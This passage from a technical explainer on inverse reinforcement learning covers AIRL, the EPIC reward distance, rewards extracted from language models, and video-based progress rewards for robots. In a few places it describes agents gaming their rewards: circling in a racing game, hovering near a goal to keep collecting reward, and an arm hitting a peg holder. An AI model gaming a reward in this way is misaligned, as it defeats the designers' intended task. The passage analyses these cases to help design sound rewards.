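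A deadline helps because the future matters less to the expert as the end approaches. On the last press, the room has no value, so an expert with the room reward has no preference between the buttons. Cao and colleagues show that one environment is enough if the reward does not change over time, the designer knows the reward for the final state, and the agent can reach every state with sufficiently varied actions. For deterministic tasks whose starting state can lead back to itself, a deadline of d + 1 steps is enough if every state is within d steps of the start.

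These results assume perfect knowledge of the policy. Cao and colleagues warn that estimation errors can make the equations unreliable when the two environments are similar. If the discount factors in the two-room example were 0.90 and 0.89, the expert with the room reward would press right 71.1% and 70.9% of the time, respectively. Detecting that difference would take hundreds of thousands of presses. And a designer often has recordings from only one environment.

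### Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning

Another solution is to restrict the form of the reward so that it cannot contain a shaping term. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built this into a method called AIRL. Like a generative adversarial network, it trains a discriminator, in this case to tell the expert's steps from the agent's own. In its simplest version, the discriminator is

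D(s, a) = exp f(s, a) / [exp f(s, a) + π(a|s)]

where f is a neural network and π(a|s) is the probability that the agent's current policy gives to the action. D is the estimated probability that the step came from the expert. Training repeats four steps:

1. The agent records trajectories with its current policy.
2. The program adjusts f to raise D on the expert's steps and lower it on the agent's.
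3. The program computes the agent's reward, log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f(s, a) − log π(a|s).
4. The agent updates its policy to increase this reward.

The term −log π(a|s) rewards the agent for keeping its choices varied, so the agent maximises f plus entropy. Fu and colleagues show that this matches the objective of maximum causal entropy IRL. AIRL improves the policy a little after each update of f instead of solving a complete reinforcement learning problem for each guess at the reward. This makes it practical for large tasks with unknown transition probabilities.

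If training reaches its optimum, the agent behaves exactly like the expert, and the discriminator can do no better than chance. Then D = ½ everywhere, so exp f(s, a) equals the expert's π(a|s), and f = log π. In the two-room example, f is −0.34 for the right button and −1.24 for the left, so this version of AIRL would return the button reward. The agent would imitate the expert well under the old wiring but fail under the new one.

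An earlier method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), uses a discriminator without this structure. At the optimum, the discriminator outputs 0.5 for every state and action, so the designer gets a policy but no usable reward.

To separate the reward from the shaping, Fu and colleagues replace f with

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

where g and h are two networks. The part with h has the form of a potential-based term. Because g depends only on the state, it cannot store a preference for a button. In the two rooms, the only way to match the expert's 71% is to make h higher by 1 in B than in A, and g must then also be higher by 1 in B. Apart from a constant, g is the room reward.

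After training, the designer keeps g as the reward for the new environment and discards h. But under the theorem's assumptions, h equals the expert's value function plus a constant, which makes it a natural potential for shaping the reward in a task that already has an environment reward. The designer would still have to set the potential of terminal states to zero.

### What the theorem assumes

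Fu and colleagues prove that a state-only reward matches the true reward up to a constant if it produces the expert's policy, the true reward also depends only on the state, and the transition rules are "decomposable". Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them. The rules are decomposable if every state is linked to every other.

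The proof starts from two state-only rewards, r and r′, that produce the same policy. Their Q values can differ only by some function c(s), which gives

r′(s) = r(s) + γE[c(s′)] − c(s)

where E[c(s′)] is the average of c over the next states. The two rewards do not depend on the action, so this average cannot depend on it either. In a deterministic environment, all the states that the agent can reach from s in one step must therefore have the same c. The links extend this equality to every state, so c is constant and the two rewards differ only by a constant.

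A ring of four cells shows what goes wrong without the links. If the agent has to move left or right at every step, it alternates between even and odd cells, and no even cell is linked to an odd one. With γ = 0.9, a designer could add 0.9 to the reward of every even cell and subtract 1 from the reward of every odd cell. This changes the discounted return of each path by an amount that depends only on the starting cell, so no demonstration could reveal the change. But if the rules later allowed the agent to stand still, it could stay in an even cell and collect the extra 0.9 at every step.

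The printed condition is not sufficient when outcomes are random. Suppose both buttons lead to room A or room B with equal probability. The rooms are linked, but every state-only reward makes the expert indifferent between the buttons, so its behaviour gives no information about the rooms. The proof fails because only the average of c over the possible next states has to be equal for all actions, not its value in each state. Fu and colleagues claim the exact formulas for g and h only for deterministic environments, so those formulas avoid this problem.

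The unknown constant is harmless in a task that never ends, but it can matter in episodes that end at success. In the five-cell corridor, suppose the inferred reward is 0.2 too high at every step. With γ = 0.9, an agent in cell 3 receives 1.2 for entering the goal but a discounted total of 2 for wandering forever.

The restriction to states also excludes rewards that depend on effort, such as a penalty for strong motor commands. Fu and colleagues prove that only a state-only reward can work under every possible set of rules, so this exclusion is unavoidable if the reward has to do that. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the same restriction for recovering a state-only true reward.

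### A moved wall and a disabled ant

Fu and colleagues first tried the method on random tasks with 16 states and 4 actions, where only one state gave a reward. The version that learned a reward depending only on the state recovered the true reward. When they changed the transition probabilities, a policy optimised for this learned reward was optimal. A new policy optimised for a learned reward that also depended on the action was only slightly better than random.

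Fu and colleagues then ran two larger transfer tests in simulation. In the maze task, a point has to get around a wall to reach a goal, and the opening moves from the left in training to the right in the test. In the other task, a four-legged "ant" learns to run forward, and for the test they shrink and disable its two front legs. In each task, they inferred a reward in the original environment and used it to train a new policy in the changed one. The table also includes GAN-GCL, an adversarial method that classifies whole trajectories instead of single steps. Each score is an average over five runs, and higher is better.

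| Method | Changed maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the true reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |
| AIRL, state-only reward | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| AIRL, state-action reward | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| GAN-GCL, state-only reward | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| GAN-GCL, state-action reward | −40.2 | −44.8 |
| GAIL, old policy reused | −29.9 | −58.8 |

In the maze, the state-only reward was almost as good as the true one. The state-action reward encouraged the agent to take the old path, which the wall now blocked. The ant trained on the state-only reward learned to turn and crawl on its hind legs, while ants trained with the other methods did not move forward at all. Still, its score was only 41% of that of an ant trained on the true reward.

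When the environment does not change, restricting the reward to states can be a disadvantage. Fu and colleagues compared the methods at imitation alone on four standard control tasks. The state-only version scored slightly below the state-action version on three. On the fourth, a two-legged running task called Half-Cheetah, it scored 892, compared with 1,840 for the state-action version and 1,811 for the expert.

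### Later criticism

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues repeated the maze test in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) and got a much worse result. They ran AIRL in the original maze, then trained policies from scratch on the rewards it inferred, with nine runs for each reward. Policies trained on the inferred state-only reward averaged −27.3 in the original maze and −22.7 in the changed one, while policies trained on the true reward averaged −5.19 and −6.59.

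The failure in the original maze is more surprising, because the rules there had not changed. The policy that AIRL trained alongside the reward did well, scoring −5.43. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the reward was reasonable for the steps this policy took but not for those an untrained policy takes. This could happen because the discriminator learns only from the expert's steps and the agent's. As the agent improves, it stops visiting bad states, and further training does little to keep their rewards low. The theorem rules this out by assuming that training reaches an exact optimum in every state.

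It is unclear why Fu and colleagues had more success with the same kind of maze. Gleave and colleagues found AIRL slower and less stable than the other methods they tested, so differences in implementation or settings may be part of the reason. A policy that imitates the demonstrations well is only weak evidence that the learned reward is good, so a designer should train a new policy from scratch on that reward before relying on it elsewhere.

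The algorithm that updates the policy also matters. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a response to several critics of AIRL, uses soft actor-critic (SAC) for imitation. SAC learns from stored experience and adds an entropy bonus of its own, but this bonus prevents AIRL from recovering a transferable reward. For transfer, the paper therefore proposes using PPO within AIRL to recover the reward, then SAC to learn in the new environment. Replacing SAC with TD3, which has no entropy bonus, led to vanishing gradients.

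### Comparing rewards after removing the shaping

The usual test of an inferred reward is to train a policy on it and watch what the policy does. Gleave and colleagues point out that the policy may fail because the learning algorithm failed, even though the reward is right, or succeed even though the reward is wrong. For example, if a user prefers A to B and B to C, but the inferred reward ranks A first, then C, then B, the agent still goes to A. The error appears only when A becomes unavailable and the agent chooses C over B.

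They therefore proposed a distance between rewards that needs no policy training, called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). It first converts each reward into a standard form:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

The capital letters stand for states and actions drawn at random from fixed distributions. Shaping with a potential that is high in s lowers R(s, a, s′) and the average of R(s, A, S′) by the same amount. The formula subtracts that average, so the potential of s cancels. The potential of s′ cancels in the same way. Two rewards that differ only by potential-based shaping therefore have the same standard form.

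EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a chosen set of transitions and converts it into a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2). The distance is 0 if the rewards agree perfectly and 1 if they are exact opposites. Multiplying a reward by a positive constant does not change it.

In the two-room example, the distance between the two rewards depends on which transitions are compared. If states and actions are drawn uniformly, the standard form of the room reward is +0.45 when the next room is B and −0.45 when it is A. The standard form of the button reward is +0.45 for pressing right and −0.45 for pressing left. The two always agree under the original wiring, so the distance is 0, and always disagree under the swapped wiring, so the distance is 1. If the comparison includes every combination of button and next room equally often, the distance is about 0.71.

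Gleave and colleagues recommend broad coverage of plausible transitions. They also prove that the distance limits how much reward an agent can lose by optimising the wrong function, even under new rules:

loss ≤ 16K‖R‖D / (1 − γ)

Here D is the distance, ‖R‖ measures the size of the true reward, and K is large if the comparison rarely includes transitions that the optimal policies use. The bound is loose. With γ = 0.99, K = 10 and D = 0.01, it allows a loss of 160 times ‖R‖. It is useful mainly because the possible loss shrinks to zero as D does.

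In the maze, Gleave and colleagues measured the distance between several rewards and the true one, using transitions from a random policy, an expert policy, or a mixture of both.

| Reward | Random | Expert | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on true reward values | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 |
| Preferences between trajectories | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 |
| AIRL, state-only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 |
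| AIRL, state-action | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 |

Policies trained on rewards learned from regression and preferences did about as well as those trained on the true reward, so a small distance predicted success. The researchers also designed a reward called Mirage, which matches the true reward except near one distant point, where it is higher than at the goal. The random policy and the expert rarely visit that point, so the distance computed with either one was tiny, yet policies trained on Mirage scored about −30. Only the distance computed with the mixture revealed the error. EPIC also needs the true reward or a trusted substitute for comparison, which a designer rarely has outside a benchmark.

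Because the standard form combines states at random, EPIC has to evaluate R on transitions that may never have appeared in training. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that a learned reward can be inaccurate on such transitions, and proposes a comparison that takes the transition rules into account. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) addresses the related problem of data that cover few transitions. But a comparison limited to transitions possible under the original wiring would find no difference between the room reward and the button reward, so avoiding unreliable values can hide errors that matter when the rules change.

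### Reading a reward out of a language model

The formula of Cao and colleagues can also turn a known policy into a reward. A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The state s is the text so far, the action a is the next token, and the model gives π(a|s) directly. Adding a token always has the same result, so the transition rules are also known. The formula then gives

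r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γv(s′)

which assigns a reward to every token, not just to the finished text.

The survey *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025) cites a finding that any language model trained by standard next-token prediction contains a powerful general-purpose reward model. Such a reward is expected to exist, because every policy that gives each action a positive probability is optimal for some reward. The important claim is that the reward is useful for judging text.

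If γ = 1 and the value at the end of the text is zero, the terms in v telescope, so the total reward for a response is λ times its log-probability plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. Every choice of v therefore ranks complete responses to the same prompt by their probability under the model.

A probable response is not necessarily a good one. If the model gives a popular misconception a probability of 0.6 and the correct answer 0.1, the misconception gets the higher reward. Length also affects the reward. Three tokens with a probability of 0.5 each have a total log-probability of −2.08, while ten tokens with a probability of 0.8 each have −2.23, so the shorter response gets a higher reward even though each of its tokens was less predictable.

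This reward also adds no information to the model it came from. If the same model trains on it with an entropy bonus of weight λ, its current policy is already optimal. With a smaller bonus, the model concentrates on its most probable responses, which may still improve its answers if the most probable response is usually correct. The reward for each token could also help train another model. In both cases, v can affect the speed of learning but not the ranking of complete responses.

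AIRL's method of separating the reward from the shaping does not work here. Each text has only one predecessor, the same text without its last token, so texts of different lengths are never linked. But the rules for adding tokens do not change, so a shaping term cannot become outdated as it did in the two rooms.

In *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues at Google DeepMind used IRL during the fine-tuning of language models instead of extracting a reward afterwards. Ordinary next-token training adjusts π and leaves v free. They added a temporal-difference term, which links the value estimates of successive states. From their analysis of the extracted rewards, they suggest that reward functions could be more robust if developers combined imitation more closely with training on human preferences. Such preferences would also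 address the main weakness of a reward based on text alone, because a person can prefer a correct answer to which the model assigns a low probability.

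## Rewards learned from video of a task

Most of the methods so far start from recorded states, often with the demonstrator's actions. A video has no recorded actions, which rules out behaviour cloning, potentials of the form Φ(s, a) and even the pixel-based method of Hussein and colleagues. When a person demonstrates a task for a robot arm, recorded actions would help little anyway, because a hand and a gripper have different joints. The robot also cannot reach a state that looks exactly like a frame showing a human hand.

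A video records the order of events. In a successful attempt, later frames are usually closer to the goal, so a model can learn to estimate how much of the task is complete. A reward computed from this estimate is called a progress reward. It often has to be the robot's only reward, because a robot filling a glass in a real kitchen gets no signal that the glass is full unless someone installs a sensor.

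### Splitting a video into steps

Sermanet, Xu and Levine (2016), in *Unsupervised Perceptual Rewards for Imitation Learning*, showed early on that a few phone videos can be enough. They filmed about a dozen videos each of two tasks, opening a door and pouring a drink. To avoid learning about images from so little data, they passed each frame through Inception, a network already trained to classify photographs. Its internal activations, about 1.45 million numbers per frame, served as the state. The reward came from four operations:

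1. Split each video into a chosen number of steps. The program tries different cuts and keeps those that give the smallest average standard deviation of the activations within each step, so that frames in the same step look alike.
2. Score each feature by how well it identifies a step, using z = 5|μ⁺ − μ⁻| − (σ⁺ + σ⁻). Here μ⁺ and σ⁺ are the feature's mean and standard deviation in frames from that step, and μ⁻ and σ⁻ are those in all other frames. Keep the 32 best features.
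3. Fit a bell curve to each of these features. The reward for the step is the log-probability of a new frame under these curves.
4. Add the step rewards with doubling weights, R = 2R₂ + 4R₃ + 8R₄ + …, leaving out the first step because the robot starts there.

If all step rewards have the same range, the last step counts for more than all the earlier ones together. Sermanet and colleagues describe the method as a drastic simplification of maximum-entropy IRL. The method assumes that all features and moments are independent and that every trajectory is possible, so the sum Z over all trajectories has a simple formula.

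This simple model worked well with 32 to 64 selected features, but its accuracy fell to zero with more than 8,192. An ordinary linear classifier on all 1.45 million features did slightly better. On new videos divided into two steps, the steps it detected overlapped with a person's labels by 75% for the door and 69% for pouring, compared with 34% and 31% for random guesses. With three steps, the overlap fell to about 50%. In one video, the reward stayed flat while someone filled a glass, probably because the liquid was almost as transparent as the glass.

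In the robot experiment, an arm with seven joints had to open a door. It began with a movement that a person had guided by hand and that succeeded about 10% of the time, then practised in 11 rounds of 10 attempts. With the video reward, the arm learned to open the door every time, about as fast as with a reward from a motion sensor in the door handle. The video reward also worked when the videos showed only human hands. But the camera was fixed, the researchers cropped the images to the door, and the first movement was already close to a solution. The experiment therefore shows that such a reward can refine a movement, but not that it can guide a robot to one from scratch.

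### Distance to a goal image

A user can also specify a task with a photograph of the finished scene. Comparing pixels with that photograph works poorly, so Ma, Sodhani and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Universal Visual Reward and Representation via Value-Implicit Pre-Training*, trained a network φ that turns each image into a list of numbers called an embedding. In their method, VIP, the distance between two embeddings is meant to reflect how many steps separate the images:

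d(o, g) = ‖φ(o) − φ(g)‖

where o is the current image and g the goal image.

The training data came from Ego4D, a large collection of first-person videos of people doing everyday activities, and included no robots. The program cuts clips from the videos and treats the last frame of each as its goal. It then imagines a reward of −1 for every frame before the goal. The value of a frame is therefore minus the discounted number of steps remaining, and VIP sets this value equal to −d(o, g). Training minimises

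(1 − γ) E[d(o₀, g)] + ln E[exp(1 + γd(o′, g) − d(o, g))]

where o₀ is the first frame of a clip, o and o′ are consecutive frames, and E denotes an average over clips. The first term pulls the first and last frames together. The second becomes large if a frame is not about one step further from the goal than the next frame. Together they favour distances of 0 at the goal, 1 one frame earlier, 1 + γ two frames earlier, and so on. (The signs here follow the paper's derivation. Its final printed formula reverses the signs of the two distances in the exponent.)

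The robot's reward is the amount by which a step reduces the distance to the goal. With S = −d, Ma, Sodhani and colleagues rewrite it as

S(o′) − S(o) = (1 − γ)S(o′) + [γS(o′) − S(o)]

The term in square brackets is a potential-based shaping reward with S as the potential. The other term gives a small reward for being close to the goal. Without discounting, this other term disappears, leaving only the shaping reward.

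VIP's potential can define a task without an environment reward because VIP keeps the potential of the final state. The earlier result that a potential cannot define a task by itself assumes that this final potential is zero. Without discounting, the rewards in an episode add up to S at the end minus S at the start, so the robot does best by ending as close as possible to the goal image. The same final term breaks policy invariance when there is an environment reward.

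Ma, Sodhani and colleagues tested VIP on 12 tasks in a simulated kitchen, each from three camera positions. A planner tried candidate movements in the simulator and kept those with the highest reward. It solved about 30% of the tasks with VIP, and 44% when it could try more candidates. With other embeddings, more candidates often made the results worse, because a stronger search is better at finding states where a faulty reward is too high. An agent that learned by trial and error succeeded 40% of the time with VIP's reward. With only a sparse reward for success, it solved none of the tasks, though it still used VIP's network to process the images.

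On real robots, the researchers used the reward to improve cloning rather than for trial and error. They collected about 20 demonstrations per task and weighted each recorded action by exp(τR), where τ sets how strongly the reward affects the weight, so actions that made more progress counted more. The table gives success rates over ten attempts. R3M is an earlier embedding trained on the same human videos.

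| Task | VIP, weighted | VIP, unweighted | R3M, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close a drawer | 100% | 50% | 80% |
| Push a bottle | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| Place a melon | 60% | 10% | 0% |
| Fold a towel | 90% | 20% | 0% |

The reward helped most on the two harder tasks. Training the embedding on the 20 demonstrations alone gave a success rate of zero on every task, so the human videos were necessary.

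### Learning the order of frames

Yang, Tjia and colleagues (2024), in *Rank2Reward*, use a simpler training signal, namely which of two frames came later. A network gives each frame a score u(s), and the probability that frame i came after frame j is

P(i after j) = exp u(sᵢ) / [exp u(sᵢ) + exp u(sⱼ)]

Researchers use the same model for human preferences, but here the video itself supplies the answers. Training adjusts u so that the true order becomes as likely as possible. The program then compares each frame with the first one, whose score it takes to be zero:

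p(s) = 1 / [1 + exp(−u(s))]

The result is 0.5 for the first frame and approaches 1 later in the task.

The order of the frames does not determine how far apart their scores should be. If the network can order all the frames correctly, widening every gap between their scores makes the true order more likely. If the score has already reached 5 a fifth of the way through the task, p is 0.993, and the rest of the task can raise log p by less than 0.01.

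States that do not appear in the videos are another problem. In a maze with two walls, the ranking gave high values to areas that none of the 20 demonstrations had visited. Yang and colleagues therefore added a classifier D, trained like the one in AIRL to distinguish demonstrated states from the agent's own. The full reward is

r(s) = log p(s) + α[log D(s) − log(1 − D(s))]

where α sets the weight of the classifier.

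This reward clearly beat all the other methods on four of eight simulated Meta-World tasks, including hammering and assembly. A method that matches whole trajectories did noticeably better on pushing and door opening. Yang and colleagues also tested their method on six tasks with a real arm against GAIL, which is roughly the same method without the ranking. Both learned to reach and to push an object. Only the version with ranking learned to draw, open a drawer and push an object around an obstacle. It also swept all the objects off a table, while GAIL left 60% of them. Each of these real-arm tasks took less than two hours of practice. Yang and colleagues note that the classifier is sensitive to changes in the background and that the difference between human hands and robot grippers remains a problem.

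### Asking a model for a percentage

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text. The simplest way to get a progress estimate is to show it a video and ask how complete the task is in each frame. Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*, found that this fails because the model gives steadily rising percentages for almost any video, including failed attempts. Their method, Generative Value Learning (GVL), removes the clue that the order provides:

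1. Take 30 frames from the video, show the model the first one as the starting point, and shuffle the rest.
2. Describe the task and ask for a percentage for each frame in turn, with the earlier answers still visible.
3. Put the answers back into the original order.

The first frame has to stay in place because many videos look equally plausible played backwards. The method needs no training, but a few solved examples in the prompt improve it, even if the examples show people instead of robots.

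Ma, Hejna and colleagues measured quality by the rank correlation between the estimated percentages and the true order of the frames. The correlation is 1 if the percentages rise throughout a successful video. The team tested Gemini 1.5 Pro on 1,000 recordings from 50 robot datasets. On RT-1, a dataset with clear views, the average correlation was 0.74, compared with −0.08 when the model was given one frame at a time. On DROID, where the camera often missed the robot's movement or the arm hid the object, the average was −0.01. On 250 harder two-armed tasks, such as folding a dress, the median was 0.12, and it rose to 0.37 with one solved example in the prompt.

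A model that ignores the pictures and just counts frames gets a perfect score on this measure, so the researchers also tested whether GVL could recognise failures. They treated an attempt as successful if its correlation exceeded 0.5. On simulated runs of a policy that succeeded about half the time, this test was right in 71% of cases, compared with 62% when they asked the model directly whether the attempt had succeeded.

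They also used the change in percentage to weight recorded actions on a real two-armed robot, much as VIP does. Over ten attempts at each of seven tasks, weighting improved performance on four, made no difference on one and reduced it on two. The two that got worse were opening a drawer and removing gears, which had the lowest correlations (0.09 and 0.19). The overhead camera did not show enough detail to judge progress on these tasks.

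GVL works much better with Gemini than with open models. According to *TOPReward* (2026), this may be because open models have trouble writing well-formatted numbers, rather than because they understand the video poorly. *TOPReward* therefore shows the model the video up to time t, asks whether the task is complete, and uses the probability of the answer "true" as the score.

Other researchers train a dedicated reward model. In *ReWiND*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) start with a small set of demonstrations and train a model that also takes a description of the task, so it can score new variations without new demonstrations. They "rewind" successful videos to add examples of lost progress. They report that their reward did up to 2.4 times as well as other methods on measures of generalisation, and that training with it improved policies for a real two-armed robot fivefold.

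### Hovering at 90 percent

With any progress estimate Φ, the designer still has to decide how to turn it into a reward. Suppose a robot holds a cup just above a shelf. The model estimates that the task is 90% complete, and letting go of the cup would raise the estimate to 1 and end the episode. The robot can let go now or hover for 100 steps. Without discounting, it earns:

| Form of the reward | Hovering for 100 steps | Letting go |
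|---|---|---|
| The estimate Φ, at every step | 90 | 1 |
| The change in Φ, at every step | 0 | 0.1 |
| The estimate Φ, once at the end of the episode | 0.9 if time runs out | 1 |

If the designer uses the estimate as the reward at every step, the robot should hover for as long as it can, even though the estimate is perfectly accurate. This is because the rewards stop when the robot succeeds. If every episode instead lasted 100 steps and the robot could collect 1 per step after letting go, finishing would earn 100 and hovering 90. But hovering would earn more if the estimator rated the finished scene at only 0.89.

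The other two forms are closely related. Without discounting, the changes telescope, as in VIP, so they rank policies the same way a single reward at the end does, but they give the robot feedback sooner.

Discounting complicates this. As Tan and colleagues point out, paying the plain change Φ(s′) − Φ(s) while discounting future rewards alters the objective. Over an episode of T steps, the return is

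(1 − γ) Σ γᵏ⁻¹Φ(s_k) + γᵀ⁻¹Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

where the sum runs from k = 1 to T − 1. Its first term pays the robot a little for each step it spends at a high estimate. They call the result the "semantic trap".

The trap matters when the robot must undo some progress to finish. Suppose it has gripped the cup badly and has to put it down and grip it again. Putting the cup down lowers the estimate from 0.9 to 0.5, a reward of −0.4, and finishing later gives a total reward of 0.5. Without discounting, this is always worthwhile. With γ = 0.99, it is worthwhile only if the recovery takes at most 22 steps. Otherwise the robot gets more reward by staying at 0.9 forever. If a separate environment reward marks success and the designer uses the shaping form of Ng and colleagues, with zero potential at the end, the robot should always recover, because it never gets the success reward by staying at 0.9.

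The published systems differ in which form they use:

- Sermanet and colleagues pay their combined step reward at every moment. The doubling weights make staying at the last step the best option, provided that the episode continues after success.
- Rank2Reward also pays at every step, but log p is negative. Leaving out the classifier term, hovering at p = 0.9 costs about 0.1 per step, so the robot has a reason to finish. In a task where failure also ends the episode, the same penalty would be a reason to fail quickly.
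- VIP pays the plain change as the only reward.
- GVL uses changes to weight recorded actions, so no agent can collect them by hovering.
- Robo-Dopamine, the system of Tan and colleagues, estimates changes between states and uses a potential-based reward.

### Scoring failed attempts

*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) gives a single reward at the end of each attempt. Its model scores a video of the complete attempt from 1 (no relevant change) to 5 (all requirements met). In an initial comparison of learned rewards on three simulated tasks, a progress score, whether continuous or five-level, worked almost as well as the simulator's true success signal, while a yes-or-no judgement worked much worse.

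Training such a model requires failures, but public robot datasets consist mostly of successes. The researchers therefore made failures from successful videos by cutting them short or pairing them with a different instruction. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a partial success for "place the pepper on the shelf" and a failure for "clean the pot". They also added real attempts from RoboArena, where people had scored both successes and failures. The training set contained 45,072 scored attempts. For the test, people checked the scores of 2,831 attempts at tasks whose descriptions did not appear in training.

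The table shows how far the scores were from the correct ones on average. RoboReward 8B is a version of the open model Qwen3-VL that the researchers trained on their data.

| Model | Average error, all data | Average error, RoboArena |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 1.03 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.85 | 1.23 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, without this training | 0.89 | 0.85 |
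| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

These are six of the 22 models tested. The general-purpose ones date from 2025, so newer versions may do better.

The averages don't show the large differences between robots, scenes and camera views. GPT-5's error was 0.28 on one dataset and 1.37 on another, and Gemini 3 Pro's ranged from 0.37 to 1.49. RoboReward 8B, the best model overall, had an error of 1.39 on a two-armed robot. On a five-point scale, an error that large can easily give a failure the score of a near-success.

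Lee and colleagues also trained a smaller version of the model with and without the artificial failures. Without them, the overall error rose from 0.85 to 1.45, but the error on RoboArena, where the failures are real, stayed almost the same (0.81 with them and 0.80 without). They conclude that RoboArena covers too few situations, since all its data come from one type of robot. However, the artificial failures in the test came from the same procedure as those in training, so part of the overall gain may reflect familiarity with that procedure.

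The strongest evidence comes from reinforcement learning on a real arm, in two settings absent from the model's training data. The arm started with a weak policy, practised for 6,000 steps with each reward, and was then scored on its successes in 20 attempts.

| Reward | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Person judging success | 75% | 90% |
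| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

With 20 attempts, the difference between 50% and 75% could be chance, but the difference between 10% and 50% probably is not. The ranking also matches the benchmark. In the simulated tasks, a reward model's accuracy on recorded attempts correlated at 0.83 with the success of the policy trained on it. A designer can therefore test reward models on recordings and reject poor ones before any robot practises with them.

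### Camera angles, recoveries and memory

A single score at the end gives no guidance during a long task, so much recent work returns to scoring every step. *Robometer* (2026) trains one model to predict progress, recognise success and compare attempts. VLAC compares images from before and after an action and directly predicts how much progress was gained or lost. In *SOLE-R1* (2026), a model's reasoning about the video supplies the robot's only reward. The paper's prompt for two Gemini models includes the previous image and estimate, warns that the estimate may be wrong, and asks for a conservative answer when the model is unsure.

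Changes in camera view still often cause errors, as they did for ReWiND in Xu and colleagues' robot tests. *PROGRESSLM* (2026) tested 14 vision-language models on more than 3,000 questions, each pairing a demonstration with one image from a later attempt. The models' progress estimates were unstable when the viewpoint changed or when text replaced the images in the demonstration. The models also did badly on unanswerable questions, where the right response is to give no estimate. A reward model that always returns a number will assign a reward even when an arm is blocking the view.

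Failed attempts are also difficult to score. *D&A* (2026) reports that existing methods often give failed attempts credit for progress, because they assume success or rely on the order of frames. The most capable models, when simply prompted, detect only whether the task succeeded and miss partial progress. In *D&A*, the model first describes in words what changes in the scene, then scores this description against a written definition of success. According to its abstract, this matches or beats specially trained reward models without any training.

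Newer benchmarks test such cases directly. The benchmark in *HELP* (2026) includes failed grasps, dropped objects and recoveries, and checks whether a model can tell if progress increased, stayed the same or decreased between neighbouring frames. *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (2026) focuses on the same problem.

Part of the difficulty is that many models use the fraction of time elapsed as their training label, which treats a long, careful alignment as steady progress and a sudden success as a small step. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) add in their survey, *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, that a single image may not contain enough information. If a robot has to move three identical objects, picking up the first looks much like picking up the second, so a model without memory gives both moments a similar score. A longer video history would help, but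 large models already take too long to run at every control step. They suggest using a small, fast model for most steps and consulting a large one only at important transitions or when the small one is unsure.

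## What happens when the demonstrations or the learned reward are wrong

If demonstrations only supply a potential, it seems that poor ones can do no worse than waste training time. The theorem of Ng and colleagues supports this claim, but only if four premises hold:

- The environment reward describes the task correctly.
- The shaping reward meets every condition of the theorem.
- The agent trains long enough to reach the optimal policy, and its table or network can represent the values it needs.
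- The potential does not steer exploration away from success.

Without an environment reward, the claim does not apply at all, because an error in the learned function changes the task itself.

### An environment reward that describes the task

A sparse reward makes this premise plausible, because the designer only has to recognise success. But in OpenAI's racing game, going in circles earned more reward than finishing the race. Suppose a designer turned recordings of skilled players finishing a hundred races into a potential. The agent might finish races early in training, but policy invariance means that circling would still be optimal, and with enough practice the agent would learn to circle. Wu and colleagues' robot arm had a milder version of this problem. To save time, it began hitting the peg holder, which its reward did not penalise.

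### A shaping reward that meets the conditions

A designer can check the conditions before training starts, but several published methods violate one of them. Hussein and colleagues drop the last shaping reward, Zhao and colleagues do not require a terminal potential of zero, and dynamic shaping leaves out a correction.

A mismatched discount factor is easy to overlook. Suppose the designer computes F with γ₁ while the agent discounts with γ₂. Then

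F = [γ₂Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s′)

The part in brackets is harmless, but the rest is an ordinary bonus for being in states with a high potential. With γ₁ = 0.995, γ₂ = 0.99 and a potential of 1, an agent that stays in such a state forever collects 0.005 per step, for a discounted total of 0.5, which is half the value of a goal worth 1.

### Enough training

Results on small tasks support this premise. Devlin and Kudenko's agents found the shortest route through their maze even with random potentials. Results on larger tasks are less reassuring. Müller and Kudenko found that adding a constant to the potential can determine whether an agent converges in the time available, and Wu and colleagues warn that sharp peaks in a potential can trap a policy network. In Suay and colleagues' Mario experiment, HAT collected a third less reward than the unshaped agent over 20,000 episodes, even though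 the effect of starting values should fade with training.

### Exploration that still reaches success

Proofs that Q estimates converge assume that the agent keeps trying every action in every state. Occasional random actions satisfy this in principle, but they may take a very long time to undo a bad preference. In a five-step corridor, an agent that moves at random reaches the end in 30 steps on average. If a misleading potential makes the agent prefer stepping left, and it acts at random on 10% of its steps, it steps right only 5% of the time. It would then need about 2.9 million steps on average to reach the end if the preference lasted. A tabular learner with discounting would normally correct the preference much sooner, because its estimates for stepping left fall when no reward follows.

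Some methods can keep an agent from ever reaching the goal. Gupta and colleagues' agent, for example, could rule out the only route to success if its value estimate is zero far from the demonstrations.

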